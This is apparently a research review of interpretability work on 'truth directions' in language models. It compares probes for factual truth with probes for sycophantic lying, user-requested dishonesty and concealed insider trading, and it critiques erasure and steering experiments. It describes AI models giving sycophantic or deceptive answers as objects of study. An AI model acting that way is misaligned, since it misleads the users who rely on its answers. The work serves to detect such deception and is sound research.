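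Some of the apparent transfer among the five kinds of truth could come from probes detecting negation. For four of the five, another language model wrote the false statements by altering true ones, often by adding "not" or "never", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly". A probe that detects negation could therefore get some statements right in all four datasets. Other alterations, such as replacing Paris with Berlin, limit the problem. Transfer to the ethical data is better evidence because there the model calls an action either "wrong" or "not wrong", and either reply can be correct. Testing the probes on true statements that contain "not" would show directly whether they rely on negation.

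The labels for expectation-inverted lying are the reverse of literal truth, so a perfect probe for literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on them, and a perfect probe for what the user asked for would have an AUROC of 1. A value near 0.55 fits neither. The joint probe has to score true statements high when the user has asked for a fact and low when the user has asked for dishonesty, so it can't be detecting literal truth and is better described as detecting honesty by the standards of the conversation.

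One version of the sycophancy data kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so the labels agreed with truth, with the honest reply true and the sycophantic one false. The factual probes still failed on this version, whereas a probe fitted to sycophancy scored above 0.95 on held-out cases, so the factual probes clearly have a different readout from the sycophancy probe on these inputs.

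The reason for the difference is less clear. The sycophancy prompts are long and end in a lettered answer, unlike the short statements used to fit the factual probes, and a change of format can make a probe fail. A good control would be the same questions in the same layout, without the user's opinion. One result suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. With a stronger penalty on large weights, probes fitted to four kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B, before its training as a chat assistant, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model were 0.74 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that this later training makes the model represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood, and that this may be why chat models are more sycophantic.

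The ordinary cosine can also be misleading in these data. It was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including definitional and empirical truth, even though the AUROC after transfer between those two was 0.99. Across all pairs, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC and the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98%, though the 98% is partly a consequence of how the covariance-weighted cosine and AUROC are related. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* attributes the modest correlation that Azizian and colleagues found to their use of the ordinary cosine.

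### Erasing directions in stages

To find both general and dataset-specific directions, the researchers used a staged version of INLP, the procedure that repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction. They first fitted probes to all the data and removed five directions that worked on every dataset. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test of concealed insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, and finally fitted probes to each dataset alone. Most of these last directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others.

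The five general directions don't amount to five general features, for the same reasons that apply to any count from this procedure. The numbers of directions removed at the later stages also differ between the main description and the appendix. The specific directions show that each dataset has a usable signal that the others lack. The researchers had already removed everything they could find in common, so this signal could be a special kind of truth or a quirk of how the dataset was written.

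A second experiment used LEACE to erase the true-false label for one kind of truth at a time, then refitted the probes. The probes fell to chance on the erased kind, as LEACE guarantees. They stayed perfect on the kind they were fitted to, but their transfer to the remaining kinds was uneven and depended on which kind had been erased.

This result does rule out the simplest version of a single truth feature, in which the difference between the average true and average false activation is the same vector for every kind of truth. LEACE subtracts along that difference, so if the vector were the same, erasing one kind would erase all of them. But even a small variation between kinds could let a probe detect the others after erasure, because a probe can exploit a faint signal in a direction with almost no noise. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the truth signal is shared.

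### Is the general direction a mixture?

The steering experiment used a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, the researchers measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a direction at layer 15 and measured how the gap changed. Directions specific to one dataset widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction narrowed it by 0.07, which lowers those odds by about 7%.

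To explain this, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that the general direction may be a weighted sum of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. Such a sum can be a good probe, as the sum of seven unrelated detectors showed. But the general direction can't be a weighted sum of the specific directions that the staged procedure found. The procedure removes the general direction before it fits the specific ones, so they are all orthogonal to it, and so is any weighted sum of them. The sum would have to be of other vectors, such as the probes fitted to each dataset before any removal. One could test this by restricting the joint probe to weighted sums of those probes and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

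The signs of the effects also fit the suggestion poorly. Suppose the general direction were an equal mixture of 14 orthogonal directions with an average effect of +0.05, and that small effects add up. Scaled to the same length, the mixture would have an effect of √14 × 0.05, or about +0.19. If the 14 directions were all parallel, the effect would still be +0.05. The general direction's effect of −0.07 therefore requires a mixture dominated by directions with negative effects. There is one candidate, the direction specific to sycophancy, which reduced the gap even more than the general one did. The researchers point out that the general direction combines factual and sycophantic variation, whereas the test contained only factual questions.

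The test used factual questions, which gave an advantage to directions fitted to factual statements. The general direction might do better at stopping a model from giving in to a user. The effects were also small. They were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. The researchers describe no comparison with random directions or with directions fitted to shuffled labels, so we don't know whether an arbitrary push of the same size would also move the gap by 0.05. They also pushed with only one coefficient, −2, so they didn't test whether pushing the other way reverses the effects, as it should if the effects are about truth.

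### Which distinctions hold up

The next table sorts the main claims of distinctness by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Main evidence | Do separating inputs support it? | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own truth direction (Azizian and colleagues) | Ordinary cosine, sparse probes and failed transfer | Not tested with question difficulty held fixed | None |
| Each skill has its own truth mechanism (Orgad and colleagues) | Failed transfer | Not tested with question difficulty held fixed | None |
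| Correctness on science questions and on TruthfulQA are independent (Armstrong and colleagues) | Ordinary cosine and weak transfer | Partly: misconceptions separate the readouts, but answer style might too | None |
| General truth differs from polarity-dependent truth (Bürger and colleagues) | Reversed rankings on negated statements | Yes, mainly in early layers | For the general direction only |
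| "True" and "false" are not opposites (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | Ordinary cosine between probes fitted to three classes | They support a separate familiarity signal | For "true" only |
| Sycophantic lying differs from factual falsehood (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*) | Failed transfer and covariance-weighted cosine | Yes for the readouts, though format may contribute | Small effects in one model, without a random control |

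The evidence suggests that published truth probes have more than one readout, but fewer than one per dataset. In the middle and later layers of capable models, probes for simple facts seem to share one readout across many topics and even with simple arithmetic. Probes for sycophantic lying have a different one. For probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct, the data are consistent with either several truth features or one truth feature combined with different local cues.

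We don't yet know how many causal roles these directions have. Showing that there are two would require one direction that changes what the model treats as true but not whether it agrees with a user who is wrong, and another that does the reverse. The closest result is that steering along the sycophancy direction and along most of the factual directions moved answers to factual questions in opposite ways. But the researchers did not steer the model on questions where a user pressed for a wrong answer, so half of the comparison is untested.
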